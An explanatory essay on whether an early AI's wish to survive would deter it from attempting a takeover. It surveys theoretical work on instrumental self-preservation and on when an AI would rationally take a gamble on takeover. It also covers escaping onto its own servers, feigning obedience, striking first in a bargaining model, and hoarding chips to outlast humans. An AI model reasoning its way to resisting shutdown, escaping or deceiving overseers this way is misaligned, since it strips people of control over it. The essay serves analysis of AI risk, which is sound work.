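# Would an early AI system avoid risky actions to protect itself?

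## The argument that self-preservation makes an early AI safe

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that pursues the goals its developers intend. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues other goals. Much of the field's writing is about takeover attempts, in which a misaligned AI might try to put itself permanently beyond human control and to control what humans do. A successful attempt could kill everyone or leave humanity unable to decide its own future, so writers in the field call it an existential threat.

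The self-preservation argument is a reply to that worry. It concerns the early AI system, meaning a newly built system able to plan and pursue goals in the world but not able to overpower humanity with near certainty. Such a system could try to take over and lose, and people would then delete it. If it wants to go on existing, the reasoning goes, it will leave humanity alone, at least for a while. The argument circulates mostly in blog posts and forum threads, and its defenders seldom separate the steps. There are four:

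1. A capable system with goals will want to continue existing.
2. A takeover attempt endangers the system. Failure means deletion, and success may destroy the human work that keeps the system running.
3. An agent that wants to continue existing avoids dangers like these when a safer course is open.
4. An early AI system faces both dangers and has a safer course, namely restraint: it can go on working under human control, sincerely or not.

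The conclusion is that an early AI system poses no immediate existential threat. It is limited to immediate threats because premise 4 describes a situation that can change. The four premises don't cover a later system that would be sure to win, or one that no longer needs people to run the power stations.

The discussion below starts with premise 1. *Wanting to survive and refusing to gamble* covers premise 3, and *Dependence on people for power, chips and repair* covers the part of premise 2 about human work. *Acting now or waiting* tests premise 4, since restraint may not be the safer course. *Whether a self-preserving AI would improve itself* also tests premise 4, because a system that makes itself stronger soon stops being an early one. *Misjudged odds and suspected tests* returns to premises 2 and 4, because the AI acts on the dangers it believes in, which may not be the real ones. *What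 current AI systems do when their continuation is at risk* compares premises 1 and 3 with experiments, and *Training or paying an AI to be cautious* covers ways to deliberately make premises 3 and 4 true.

### People who have made the argument

*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, contains nearly the whole chain. AIs that want to learn and grow discover that they must survive to do so; they need humans for electricity and much else; exterminating humanity would therefore be "mass suicide", and a rational AI chooses coexistence. A longer sequel by the same writer, *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, has the AI stepping in to stop nuclear proliferation and dangerous virus research, much as farmers look after cattle. (A commenter pointed out that battery hens also live in a relationship that requires their survival.)

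In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the blogger apxhard puts more weight on the danger of the fight itself. In apxhard's view, conflicts are risky and people are hard to predict, so the AI's "safest play" is to keep them happy.

Most of the replies under *The AI apocalypse myth* argued that AIs will stop depending on humans once machines can do the work. The post's writer eventually agreed that AIs will reach a stage where they no longer require humans, but hoped they would be kind by then. One commenter said that the post still gives a sound reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone, or nearly everyone, in the near or medium term, which is a much narrower and more defensible claim than the post's title.

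*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) is older than either blog and more careful. It treats the key factor in AI aggression as how the AI's expected utility from cooperating compares with its expected utility from aggression, counting both success and failure. Expected utility is the sum of the values an agent gives the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On this view, the self-preservation argument depends on cooperation having the higher expected utility for every early AI system, or nearly every one. An AI's desire to survive affects the comparison, but so does everything else it wants.

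### Why a machine would want to keep running

The usual defence of premise 1 comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is self-protection. His favourite example is a chess robot, which he discusses most fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and the number goes up with each game it wins against a good player. Nobody has given the robot a fear of death, but it wins no games if someone unplugs it, so that future scores very low. Because the robot picks the highest-scoring action, it will act to prevent the unplugging. The same reasoning leads it to harden its body and keep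 spare copies of its data in several places.

Omohundro's conclusion was the opposite of the one in the blog posts. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, and its chess utility function assigns no penalty to murder. So premise 1 establishes very little by itself. A robot that can easily get rid of the roboticist has a reason to do it, while one that would probably lose the struggle has a reason to keep playing chess instead. Premises 2 to 4 are needed to show that an early AI system would be in the second robot's position.

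Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a tidier version. Suppose an agent has a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, and the goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, the agent can make the goal more likely to be achieved if it is still around later, so it has a reason now to try to survive. Survival is then an instrumental goal, wanted because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom says explicitly that an artificial agent may place no final value on its own survival. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like those people feel. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, though almost everyone has an instrumental reason to do it. "Want" in premise 1 should likewise be read as describing which actions the system picks.

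The strength of this argument depends on how much the agent's survival helps its goal. Let *p* be the chance that the goal is achieved if the agent continues to exist, and *q* the chance if it does not. Continuing is worth (*p* − *q*) times the value the agent puts on the goal. If the agent is the only one working on the goal, *q* is small and survival matters a great deal. If the goal will be achieved or moot before anyone switches the agent off, or if others would do the job equally well, the difference is zero. The difference is negative if the agent is hindering the goal. Because the agent values survival only as a means to its goal, it will give up its existence whenever doing so advances the goal enough, which is the main problem with premise 3.

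*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, separates a weak claim, that a generic AI design *could* end up with the drives the paper describes, from a strong one, that it very likely *would*. The assessment finds strong evidence for the weak claim. That is enough to justify a warning, because even a modest chance of a dangerous AI is reason for care. But the argument that self-preservation makes an early AI safe needs the strong claim, because the threat of deletion would not deter an AI that lacks the drive to preserve itself.

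### The objection that survival drives come from evolution

An essay published by Human Progress denies premise 1, arguing that intelligence does not by itself bring a wish to live. Animals have that wish because natural selection favors survival and reproduction. According to the essay, a machine would have it only if people bred machines under similar pressure or foolishly built it in. The essay also argues that readers find the opposite view natural because, until recently, every goal-directed agent they knew had evolved. It gives the example of chess engines, which do not resist being switched off even when they are about to deliver mate.

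A chess engine represents only board positions, so unlike Omohundro's chess-playing robot, it cannot represent a roboticist unplugging it, or act to prevent that. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) says his reasoning applies to systems that can model the future effects of their actions. An early AI system can by definition plan in the world, so the reasoning applies to it as it does to the robot. The point about evolution does not count against Bostrom's argument, because he never assumed an inborn wish to live.

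The essay's better objection is that Bostrom's reasoning starts from a goal that extends into the future, and developers need not give a system such a goal. They could always give it a conditional, time-bounded goal, such as doing a task only while it is running and subject at all times to further instructions. For a system with exactly that goal, *p* − *q* is zero at the moment of switch-off, so it has no reason to resist and the argument for premise 1 does not apply to it.

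This argument faces two difficulties. The first is that developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals directly, and the goals it ends up with may differ from what the training rewarded. People worry about misaligned systems, which are by definition the ones where this went wrong. The second concerns the essay's proposed safeguard, a clause under which any resistance to shutdown sets the AI's reward to zero. If the clause removes only future reward, it gives the AI no reason to prefer obeying to resisting, because a system that has been switched off earns no future reward either. Even a slight chance of resisting undetected would then favor resistance. A penalty that also wiped out past reward would work better, but either penalty has to work on the goals the system actually has.

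The essay concedes that Darwinian competition among AIs, or self-copying in the wild, would produce AIs that are good at surviving, and it suggests banning self-replicating systems. It also dismisses simulations in which a model used blackmail to avoid being replaced, arguing that the model was acting out a role it had learned from human writing. A separate section covers these experiments.

The blog posts argue that AI is safe because it will want to survive, while Human Progress argues that it is safe because it will not. These opposite claims could both be right about different systems. A system with short, conditional goals has little reason to resist shutdown or take over anything, so it needs no deterrent. Neither argument covers a system that has far-reaching goals but places little value on its own survival.

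### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Some researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with proofs. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examines the attempts in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The result that bears most directly on survival is one that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

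Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can obtain starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts so that power depends only on what the agent can get afterwards. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The theorem is that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Moving to the state with more futures also tends to be the best action.

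An agent that is switched off can't reach any other state, so shutdown is rarely its best option. As a simplified example, suppose a far-sighted agent can settle permanently in any one of 100 states, 99 with the power on and one with it off, and each state has a different reward. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 1% of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. In the other 99%, the agent does best by staying on.

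Thorstad answers with what he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single off state with a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, each of them a harmless inner process like counting sheep. With 9,900 such states against the 99 outside, the same count puts the highest reward inside Dreamland about 99% of the time. Taken at face value, the theorem then predicts that most agents will enter Dreamland and stay there, which would make adding it an easy way to remove the danger. Someone might object that a clever agent would see counting sheep as no better than being off, but that objection depends on what the agent values rather than on the number of states, and the theorem doesn't address what agents value.

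Thorstad has a related objection to the shuffling, which is that developers do not assign rewards at random. In his example, a person who meets an old lady can help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values over those four acts give the highest value to something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a halfway decent person to hurt her. Thorstad also doubts that simple reward-collecting agents are a fair model of a machine clever enough to defeat humanity.

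The critique badly weakens the proof of premise 1. It does less damage to Bostrom's informal argument, which never relied on counting. An agent whose goal concerns the outside world will rate every sheep-counting state as low as being off, and will avoid them all for the same reason. Thorstad says less formal arguments are one avenue still open. But the critique does undermine any claim to have proven that minds in general, picked without regard to how people design them, resist shutdown.

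Thorstad's main target is a different step. He distinguishes the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goals from the claims that agents will pursue those things and that they will pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorems show at most that agents will keep their options open and avoid shutdown. This weakens the argument that AI will seize the world, but it comes close to supporting the self-preservation argument, because premise 1 requires only an agent that avoids shutdown.

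Thorstad also reports work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that seems to support the argument even more. Gallow finds that if we assume little about the designers, the only things a wide range of agents will pursue are keeping their options open, keeping their current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. He adds that disempowering humanity might close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. None of this shows that an early AI would hold back, but a system that tries to leave less to chance has at least some reason to avoid a war it is as likely to lose as to win.

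### One copy, the weights or the goals

Premise 1 is that the system will want *itself* to continue. This idea is simple for a chess robot with one body, but for a trained AI model, "itself" could mean at least three things: the weights, an instance, or the goals. The weights are the stored numbers that make up the trained model. An instance is one running copy of those weights, and a developer may run thousands at once. The goals are whatever the system is trying to bring about, which another system could share.

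Bostrom considers keeping one's final goals "even more fundamental" than survival. He thinks people tend to see it the other way round because survival is usually among their final goals. A software agent can switch bodies and make exact duplicates of itself, so preserving a particular machine or file need not matter much to it. He imagines populations of such agents that are easier to sort by their goals, into "teleological threads", than into separate persons.

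Calculating *p* − *q* shows where the candidates differ. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of achieving its goal if nothing disturbs it. The figures below are invented to show how the cases rank.

| What happens | Instance | Weights | Goal | Chance of the goal afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People delete every copy | lost | lost | lost | 10% | −50 points |
| One instance ends, copies run on | lost | kept | kept | 59% | −1 point |
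| Retraining to an unrelated goal | replaced | altered | lost | 5% | −55 points |
| Retraining that keeps part of the goal | replaced | altered | partly kept | 30% | −30 points |
| A stronger AI with the same goal takes over, and the old one is deleted | lost | lost | kept | 90% | +30 points |

If one instance of an AI ends while its copies keep running, its goal is barely set back. Omohundro agrees that losing any particular copy becomes "less catastrophic" when there are many, but he still expects copies to guard themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. That reasoning seems right for helpers that an AI has built or hired, but rather weak for exact duplicates. It also assumes that the instances share a goal. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* distinguishes purposefulness within a single instance, such as one chat session, from purposefulness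 across all instances, and predicts that training will push systems towards the latter, since instances that undo one another's work are inefficient. A system whose goals still cover only a single session has no reason to outlive that session and little use for a takeover.

An AI that values its weights and an AI that values its goal would differ most over retraining. The first might accept it, since the file still exists and runs. The second should find thorough retraining slightly worse than deletion, because the new system would use the same abilities for something else and might compete for the same resources. Omohundro calls the utility function "the most precious part of a system", and his chess robot resists even an added taste for checkers because it would then play less chess. But he also describes systems that accept changes under pressure. A defeated military system will accept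 a modification that keeps some of its goals rather than be completely destroyed, and a criminal system may accept "rehabilitation" to stay out of prison. The table is consistent with this, since partial retraining loses the AI 30 points and deletion loses it 50. Bostrom adds that an agent might willingly make keeping its promises a final goal, so that others can trust it in a deal.

*Basic AI drives*, on the LessWrong Wiki, describes a pathological case in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals may conclude that it should destroy itself and let the other take charge. This choice is not pathological for a goal-driven agent, because the more capable AI is better able to achieve the goal. It is a problem only for someone who expected self-preservation to restrain the agent.

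The losses that could deter the AI under premise 2 therefore depend on what it values and whether it expects its successors to share its goals. Deletion would be a serious loss to an AI that values its weights. An AI that expects its successors to share its goals would lose more if people investigated after a failed takeover attempt, found the goal and trained it out of every later model. An AI that expects its successors to have different goals would lose nearly everything if it were deleted, but also if it were retired in the ordinary way after years of good behaviour.

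## Wanting to survive and refusing to gamble

Premise 3 is that an agent that wants to continue existing avoids danger when a safer course is open. People often don't behave like this. Most want to live, yet they drive to work and some climb mountains, because they want other things too and judge the risk worth taking. An AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover faces the same kind of trade-off, and a little algebra gives the chance of success above which the attempt is the better choice.

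### The chance of success that justifies an attempt

Let W, F and R be the values that the AI puts on winning, on failing and on restraint. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds (the previous section used the letter for something else). The attempt has an expected utility of *p*W + (1 − *p*)F, and the AI prefers it to restraint when that sum is larger than R. Rearranging gives

*p* > (R − F) / (W − F)

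The fraction on the right is the AI's threshold. R − F is what the AI loses if it gives up restraint and then fails, and W − F is the difference between its best and worst outcomes.

Suppose that failure leaves the AI with 0 units of resources, restraint gives it 1 unit, and winning gives it 1,000,000. The threshold then depends on how much the AI values *w* units:

| Value of *w* units | Value of restraint | Value of winning | Threshold |
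|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 1 | 1,000,000 | one in a million |
| √*w* | 1 | 1,000 | one in a thousand |
| *w*/(1 + *w*) | 0.5 | 0.999999 | about one half |

All three AIs get nothing if people delete them, so all three want to survive in the sense of premise 1. But the AI in the top row would risk its existence for a one-in-500,000 chance of success, while the AI in the bottom row would refuse any gamble with less than even odds. So wanting to survive doesn't by itself determine how cautious an agent is. The difference comes from risk aversion, which means preferring a smaller sure gain to a gamble with a higher average gain, because each further unit of resources is worth less. The AI in the bottom row gets half of all the value it could ever have from its first unit.

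For premise 3 to hold, restraint has to satisfy most of what the AI wants. It isn't enough for the value of resources to level off eventually. An AI with the value *w*/(1,000,000 + *w*) also cares less and less about each further unit, but its value levels off around a million units rather than around one. Restraint is worth about a millionth to this AI and winning is worth a half, so its threshold is two in a million, which makes it almost as reckless as the AI in the top row.

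Anna Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work with Shulman, makes the same point with a different family of goals. Her AIs want as many copies as possible of some genome, up to a limit *n*, and choose between a trillionth of the universe for certain and a 10% chance of all of it. If a trillionth is enough for *n* copies, the AI takes the sure thing. If *n* is about as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI gambles, because it values the whole universe a trillion times as much as a trillionth of it.

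Salamon's strangest case is an AI with an *n* far larger than the universe could hold. Such an AI might give a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to some exotic physics that allows 10²⁰⁰ copies. That tiny chance outweighs everything it could achieve with ordinary resources, so the AI would put all its effort into physics experiments. Salamon suggests that it may then be fairly risk-averse, since a trillion times the resources does not make an AI a trillion times better at physics. This seems plausible, but it depends on what the experiments require. If the decisive one needed a machine the size of a solar system, a trillionth of the universe might be enough, while a single laboratory might be useless.

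### An agent that cares only about surviving

Perhaps the blog posts are about a simpler agent that wants only to survive. It values survival at 1 and deletion at 0. If winning guarantees survival and failure guarantees deletion, its threshold is its chance of surviving under restraint. When that chance is 95%, the agent is extremely cautious and premise 3 describes it well. When that chance is only 5%, the agent revolts even with a 10% chance of winning, which means accepting a 90% chance of deletion.

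Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works through a version of this case in which time passes in steps. The AI collects the same reward *r* at every step whether or not people control it, so the only thing it gains from a takeover is safety from shutdown. People shut it down with probability *s* at each step. With γ weighting later rewards as in the power formula above, cooperating forever is worth

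*r* / (1 − γ(1 − *s*))

and an immediate takeover is worth

−C + γ*r* / (1 − γ)

where C is the one-off cost of the fight. With γ at 0.99 and *s* at 1%, cooperation is worth about 50*r* and takeover is worth 99*r* − C. The AI therefore does better by taking over unless the fight costs it more than about 49 steps' worth of reward. Saklakov concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a capable and far-sighted AI will choose confrontation by default.

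That conclusion depends heavily on an assumption Saklakov makes for simplicity, which is that a takeover never fails. An early AI system could fail, and this is the danger in premise 2, so the model as it stands describes a later and stronger system. It is easy to put the danger back. Suppose that the AI succeeds with probability *p*, that people delete it if it fails, and that the fight costs nothing else. The threshold is then the value of cooperating divided by 99*r*:

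| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91*r* | 92% |
| 1% | 50*r* | 51% |
| 10% | 9*r* | 9% |

The agent in every row is the same, with the same interest in survival. Its caution depends almost entirely on how likely people are to switch it off while it behaves well, so humans are one of the dangers it has to weigh (*Acting now or waiting* discusses this). Developers who are quick to shut systems down make restraint less attractive, although they presumably also make a takeover less likely to succeed.

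If holding back is worth no more to an AI than trying and failing, the threshold falls to zero and any chance of success is enough. The AI at the end of the previous section, which expects developers to retire it and train successors with different goals, is close to this position. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build AIs that are misaligned but not enormously capable. Many of these AIs reason that some other prototype might be more capable. They turn against people even though they know they will probably lose, because they expect an even lower chance of achieving their goals if they hold back.

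In Sotala's scenario, the AIs do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He uses "catastrophic" for events that kill at least ten million people, which is far short of extinction, though he adds that the resulting turmoil could make the next AI harder to stop. So even where premise 3 fails, the narrow conclusion about *existential* threats might hold for a while, because the desperate AIs are mostly too weak to win. This would be poor protection, since millions of people could still die, and self-preservation would play no part in it.

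Sotala also notes that an AI that turns on its creators need not be aiming to take over the world. It might only want to act more autonomously or be able to resist other AIs. The rule has so far compared just two options, but once these smaller aims are included, an AI much too cautious to attack humanity can still be willing to break out. If the √*w* AI from the first table has a 1-in-2,000 chance of taking over, the attempt is worth 0.5 to it and restraint is worth 1, so it doesn't try. But if it also has a 30% chance of escaping onto its own servers and gaining 100 units, trying to escape is worth 3, so it does that instead.

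### Weaker AIs and weaker motives

Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to Omohundro's drives in 2010. The AIs he considers are indifferent to people and could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity, which fits the early AI system closely. His central observation is that a weaker AI is less likely to win a conflict and therefore has less motive to start one, so weakness reduces the danger in two ways.

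To see how much the second effect could matter, suppose there are many AIs whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If each has a 10% chance of winning, only the tenth with thresholds below 10% will attempt a takeover, and a tenth of those will succeed. So 1% of the whole group succeeds, compared with 10% if all of them had attacked. If each has a 50% chance of winning, 25% of the group succeeds. But if nearly all the thresholds are near zero, as for the AI with the linear value *w*, nearly every AI attacks and the second effect disappears.

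So Shulman's argument is only as strong as the case for expecting AIs to be risk-averse. His conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, claims that many different utility functions lead to risk aversion over resources, with only a narrow class of exceptions. A risk-averse AI would turn down conflict and accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it thought its victory very probable. Part of the support for the abstract's claim comes from the genome examples, which show that many goals reach diminishing returns at some scale. But the AI with the value *w*/(1,000,000 + *w*) shows why that isn't enough. To be safe, an early AI needs diminishing returns at the modest scale of what people would let it have.

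Salamon points out that people are risk-averse even when the possible gain is enormous. She cites a choice, which she credits to Posner, between a certain happy life in the United States and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. Most people apparently take the ordinary life. Salamon says she would take the gamble, but would probably change her mind if the chance were small enough. This is decent evidence that capable agents can be risk-averse in this way, but much weaker evidence about AIs, which may learn quite different preferences in training.

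Her main example is an AI in a box that can either cooperate for a reward or try to take over the universe, where it gives itself an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of getting caught and shut down. With the figures from the first table, none of the three AIs would cooperate for one unit of resources. The *w*/(1 + *w*) AI would cooperate for about 4 units out of a million, the √*w* AI would want 640,000, and the linear AI would want 800,000. Diminishing value makes it possible to secure cooperation with a small reward, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* bases its proposal for training and paying AIs on this.

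Salamon acknowledges that the AI can't be certain of its reward, because people might break the deal or human society might be too unstable to keep it. Even an AI that the reward would satisfy completely, so that the whole universe is worth no more to it, should attempt escape whenever it thinks it is more likely to escape than to receive the reward. This leaves a middle range of power in which the AI is strong enough to be worth dealing with but still trusts the deal more than its own chances of escape. Above that range, the deal fails however modest the AI's wants are. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar concession about AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

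### Carlsmith's conditions for takeover-seeking

The decision rule assumes that the AI considers a takeover at all and compares its options by their results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed a broader framework of the conditions an AI must meet before it seeks power in this way. The AI must be able to plan, must act on its plans, and must consider takeover as one of its possible plans. It must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to serve its goals. Its incentives must also make takeover more attractive than the best harmless alternative, once it has weighed the chance of success, the consequences of failure and any aversion to the means.

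Aversion to the means fits easily into the rule. If lying to people and killing them costs the AI an amount *h* whether or not the attempt succeeds, the threshold becomes

*p* > (R − F + *h*) / (W − F)

When *h* is larger than W − R, the threshold is above 100%, so the AI would not attempt even a takeover that was sure to work. This AI is safe because it refuses to attempt a takeover, and it would be just as safe if it did not care about its own survival.

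The search condition is more controversial. Developers could give low reward in training to any AI that even considers a plan for seizing power, and a system trained consistently this way might never look for one. The opposing view is that a planner capable enough to see how it could take over, and what it would gain, will come across the idea by default because it searches widely for whatever works. There is little direct evidence for either view from systems of the relevant ability. An early AI system with a low threshold is dangerous only if the second view is right.

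Carlsmith thinks the case for expecting AIs to seek takeover is cleanest for those that could take over very easily in many different ways. For weaker AIs, he sees no very clean argument that they will seek power, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. He draws an analogy to money, where few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes a lot of effort and will probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check.

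This helps the self-preservation argument but doesn't establish premise 3. An early AI system is in the position of a would-be founder, and although most people in that position don't start companies, some do. Premise 3 requires that few or no early AI systems be as willing to take risks as those founders are.

### Trade, compromise and advocacy

Some critics of the takeover argument think that writers on AI risk set R far too low. They argue that the real alternative to stealing everything is becoming very rich within a system of trade and law. Whether a takeover is worthwhile then depends on how much more the AI would gain from it, and even an easy one might not be worth the trouble. If lawful trade would bring a linear AI 900,000 of the million units, its threshold is 90% rather than one in a million. If fighting would destroy enough to leave a victorious AI with only 899,999 units, the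 AI would keep the peace even if it were certain to win.

As an AI becomes more capable, its chance of a successful takeover rises, but so does the income it could earn honestly, at least if people let it own things. AIs generally can't own things today, so for a present-day system R would have to come from the hope that future laws will let it.

An AI in that position could try to change the laws openly. Suppose it has a 20% chance of persuading people to let it have 100 units, and keeps its 1 unit if they refuse. Advocacy is then better than silent obedience for each AI in the first table, and it raises the threshold for takeover. The linear AI's threshold goes from 1 to about 21 in a million, the √*w* AI's from 0.1% to 0.28%, and the *w*/(1 + *w*) AI's from 50% to about 60%. The linear AI is still willing to gamble at terrible odds because 100 units are almost nothing compared with a million.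 Advocacy looks less safe if an AI could be retrained for admitting that it wants more.

The critics also argue that if a difference in values were enough to make violent takeover rational, history should contain many more attempts than it does. Almost everyone lives among people who do not fully share their values, and some of those people are powerful. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* answers that people are a poor comparison. A tightly coordinated human group that cared nothing for anyone else, and was powerful enough, plausibly would try to take control of everyone. Without the coordination or the complete indifference, it concedes, the outcome is hard to predict.

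Power is one of the reply's conditions, and an early AI system by definition doesn't have enough of it to be confident of winning. Power also matters in a dispute about nation states, which often have conflicting aims without destroying one another. Rory Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues fail to show that even extremely powerful AIs would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. The usual answer to the comparison with states is that they hold back partly because each can hurt the other, whereas people could not hurt a vastly stronger AI. But people can hurt an early AI, so the comparison is strongest for the systems that the self-preservation argument covers.

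Pessimists have a better reply: R is close to zero. A thoroughly misaligned AI wants nothing that people want, and people have no dependable way to promise it a share of the future in return for good behavior. Even if the incentives did favor peace, the AI might choose whichever peaceful-looking plan shifted the balance of power most in its favor. Observers could not distinguish this from the restraint that the argument predicts, since that restraint includes insincere obedience. Such behavior is consistent with an argument about immediate threats, but it gives no reassurance about later ones.

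Peaceful methods can also lead to the outcome people fear from violent ones. An AI could persuade people to adopt an ideology of obedience to it, or lobby for a law that lets its factories ruin the climate. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that an AGI, an AI with broadly human abilities, would explore an enormous range of mutually beneficial arrangements before choosing hostility. It accepts that some of these would resemble domestication, with people as the farm animals, and suggests that people might flourish under them. But domesticated people would have permanently lost control of their future, so the AI would still have taken over, with less danger to itself.

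### Bargaining and war

Political scientists have asked for decades why states fight when both sides would do better by trading. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies their answers to AIs with human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein starts from the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources of size 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. An AI with a chance *p* of winning therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and humanity expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

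If the AI and humanity are equally likely to win a war that destroys a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, if the AI wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (The paper gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is humanity's payoff from war.) The range always has width *d*, so some deal is always better for both sides than fighting, and a more destructive war leaves more room for one.

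Unlike the decision rule, the model makes R depend on *p*. An AI that could win half the time can demand 40% of everything in return for peace, and humanity has to give a stronger AI more. An AI that people allow to own nothing has a reason to fight at any odds. Goldstein's figures assume that each additional unit of resources is worth the same to the AI. A risk-averse AI would settle for less, so one that valued its share by the square root would accept 20% to avoid the same war.

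Goldstein argues that AIs and humans are nonetheless relatively likely to fight, partly because they may disagree about who would win. Test scores do not translate into a chance of victory, no such war has taken place before, and the weapons would be new. He also expects many people to be overconfident, even putting their own chance of victory at 100%. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance and people think it has a 20% chance, with *d* still at a fifth. The AI wants at least 0.4 and people will give up at most 0.36, so no deal is possible. The square-root AI would settle for 0.2, so in this case the AI's caution would prevent a war despite the disagreement.

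The second reason is that humanity can expect AIs to become stronger and so cannot trust them to keep to today's terms. Goldstein describes a game with two rounds, in which the winner of a war in the first round also takes the second. Suppose that the AI has a 10% chance of winning now and an 80% chance later, and that a war now destroys a fifth of the resources at stake in both rounds. If people fight now, they can expect 0.72 of the resources in each round, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, they can have at most all of the resources now and 0.36 later, since the AI will then be able to insist on 0.64. That totals 1.36, so they do better by attacking.

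The AI can't fix this by being more generous now, because it already offered everything it could in the first round. If it foresees the attack, it may strike first. The AI in this example strongly wants to survive and has a 90% chance of losing, but it could still start a war because peace was never really available to it. Goldstein points out that an off-switch raises a similar problem, because agreeing to one makes the AI weaker. In a related result, Saklakov finds that if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, a rational human authority that knows this will shut it down first, and no stable peace exists.

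All of this assumes "the AIs" are a side that can make a deal or fight a war. Goldstein thinks they could become one gradually, first by going on strike at companies that employ AI workers, then by pooling funds and protecting each other. He also thinks a civil war or guerrilla campaign would need much less organisation than a war between states. Still, an early AI system is more likely to be one model in one company's data center, with fewer means of fighting and nobody on the human side negotiating with it.

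Goldstein still worries that a war would escalate. Human armies limit their wars by observing obvious boundaries that both sides recognise, such as coastlines, the line between soldiers and civilians, or the line between nuclear and other weapons. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so these limits would protect only one side, and neither side could count on the other to observe them. In his example, each side's payoff is 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, but a side that limits itself while the other does not gets 0. Both may therefore choose total war out of mistrust. This prospect raises *d*, so it should make both sides keener on peace beforehand. But if the AI does misjudge and attack, the war is less likely to stop at the millions of deaths in Sotala's scenario.

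## Dependence on people for power, chips and repair

In Goldstein's bargaining model, war becomes less attractive the more it destroys. A war that killed everyone might destroy nearly everything an early AI system cares about, because people maintain the machines it runs on. This is why the blog posts describe exterminating people as suicide for the AI.

The research group AI Impacts makes the case more carefully in an essay responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would not have won such a conflict, even though people would have lost it, because the AI would soon stop working too.

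### From a running model to the mine

A model runs only while its data center has electricity, which comes from a grid that people operate and repair with parts that other people make. The chips also wear out. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, lasts about five to seven years. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Its steps take place in different parts of the world, and only a few companies can carry out each one. The supply chain also depends on mines, including the few that supply very pure quartz for silicon wafers. Its engineers learn much of their work from one another without writing it down, and other organizations have found their skills hard to copy.

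These supports would fail at very different speeds. With nobody at the power plants, the AI would probably lose electricity within days or weeks. Its chips would last for years, and it could make the supply last much longer by keeping spares in storage. If a million usable GPUs remained and the AI ran only ten thousand at a time, for six years each, the stock would last 600 years, assuming the spares did not age. Real chips would not keep that well, and neither would fans and power supplies, but the AI might still have decades to learn how to make replacements if it could keep the power on. A commenter on the essay complained that it misses obvious partial solutions, of which hoarding chips is one, because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side.

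AI Impacts considers the objection that a clever enough AI could work out the whole supply chain for itself. Perhaps it could, but it would have to practice first or risk its future on skills it had never tried. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have excellent hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. Practice would also be hard to hide, because people would probably notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid, even though they can't easily tell whether it is sincere.

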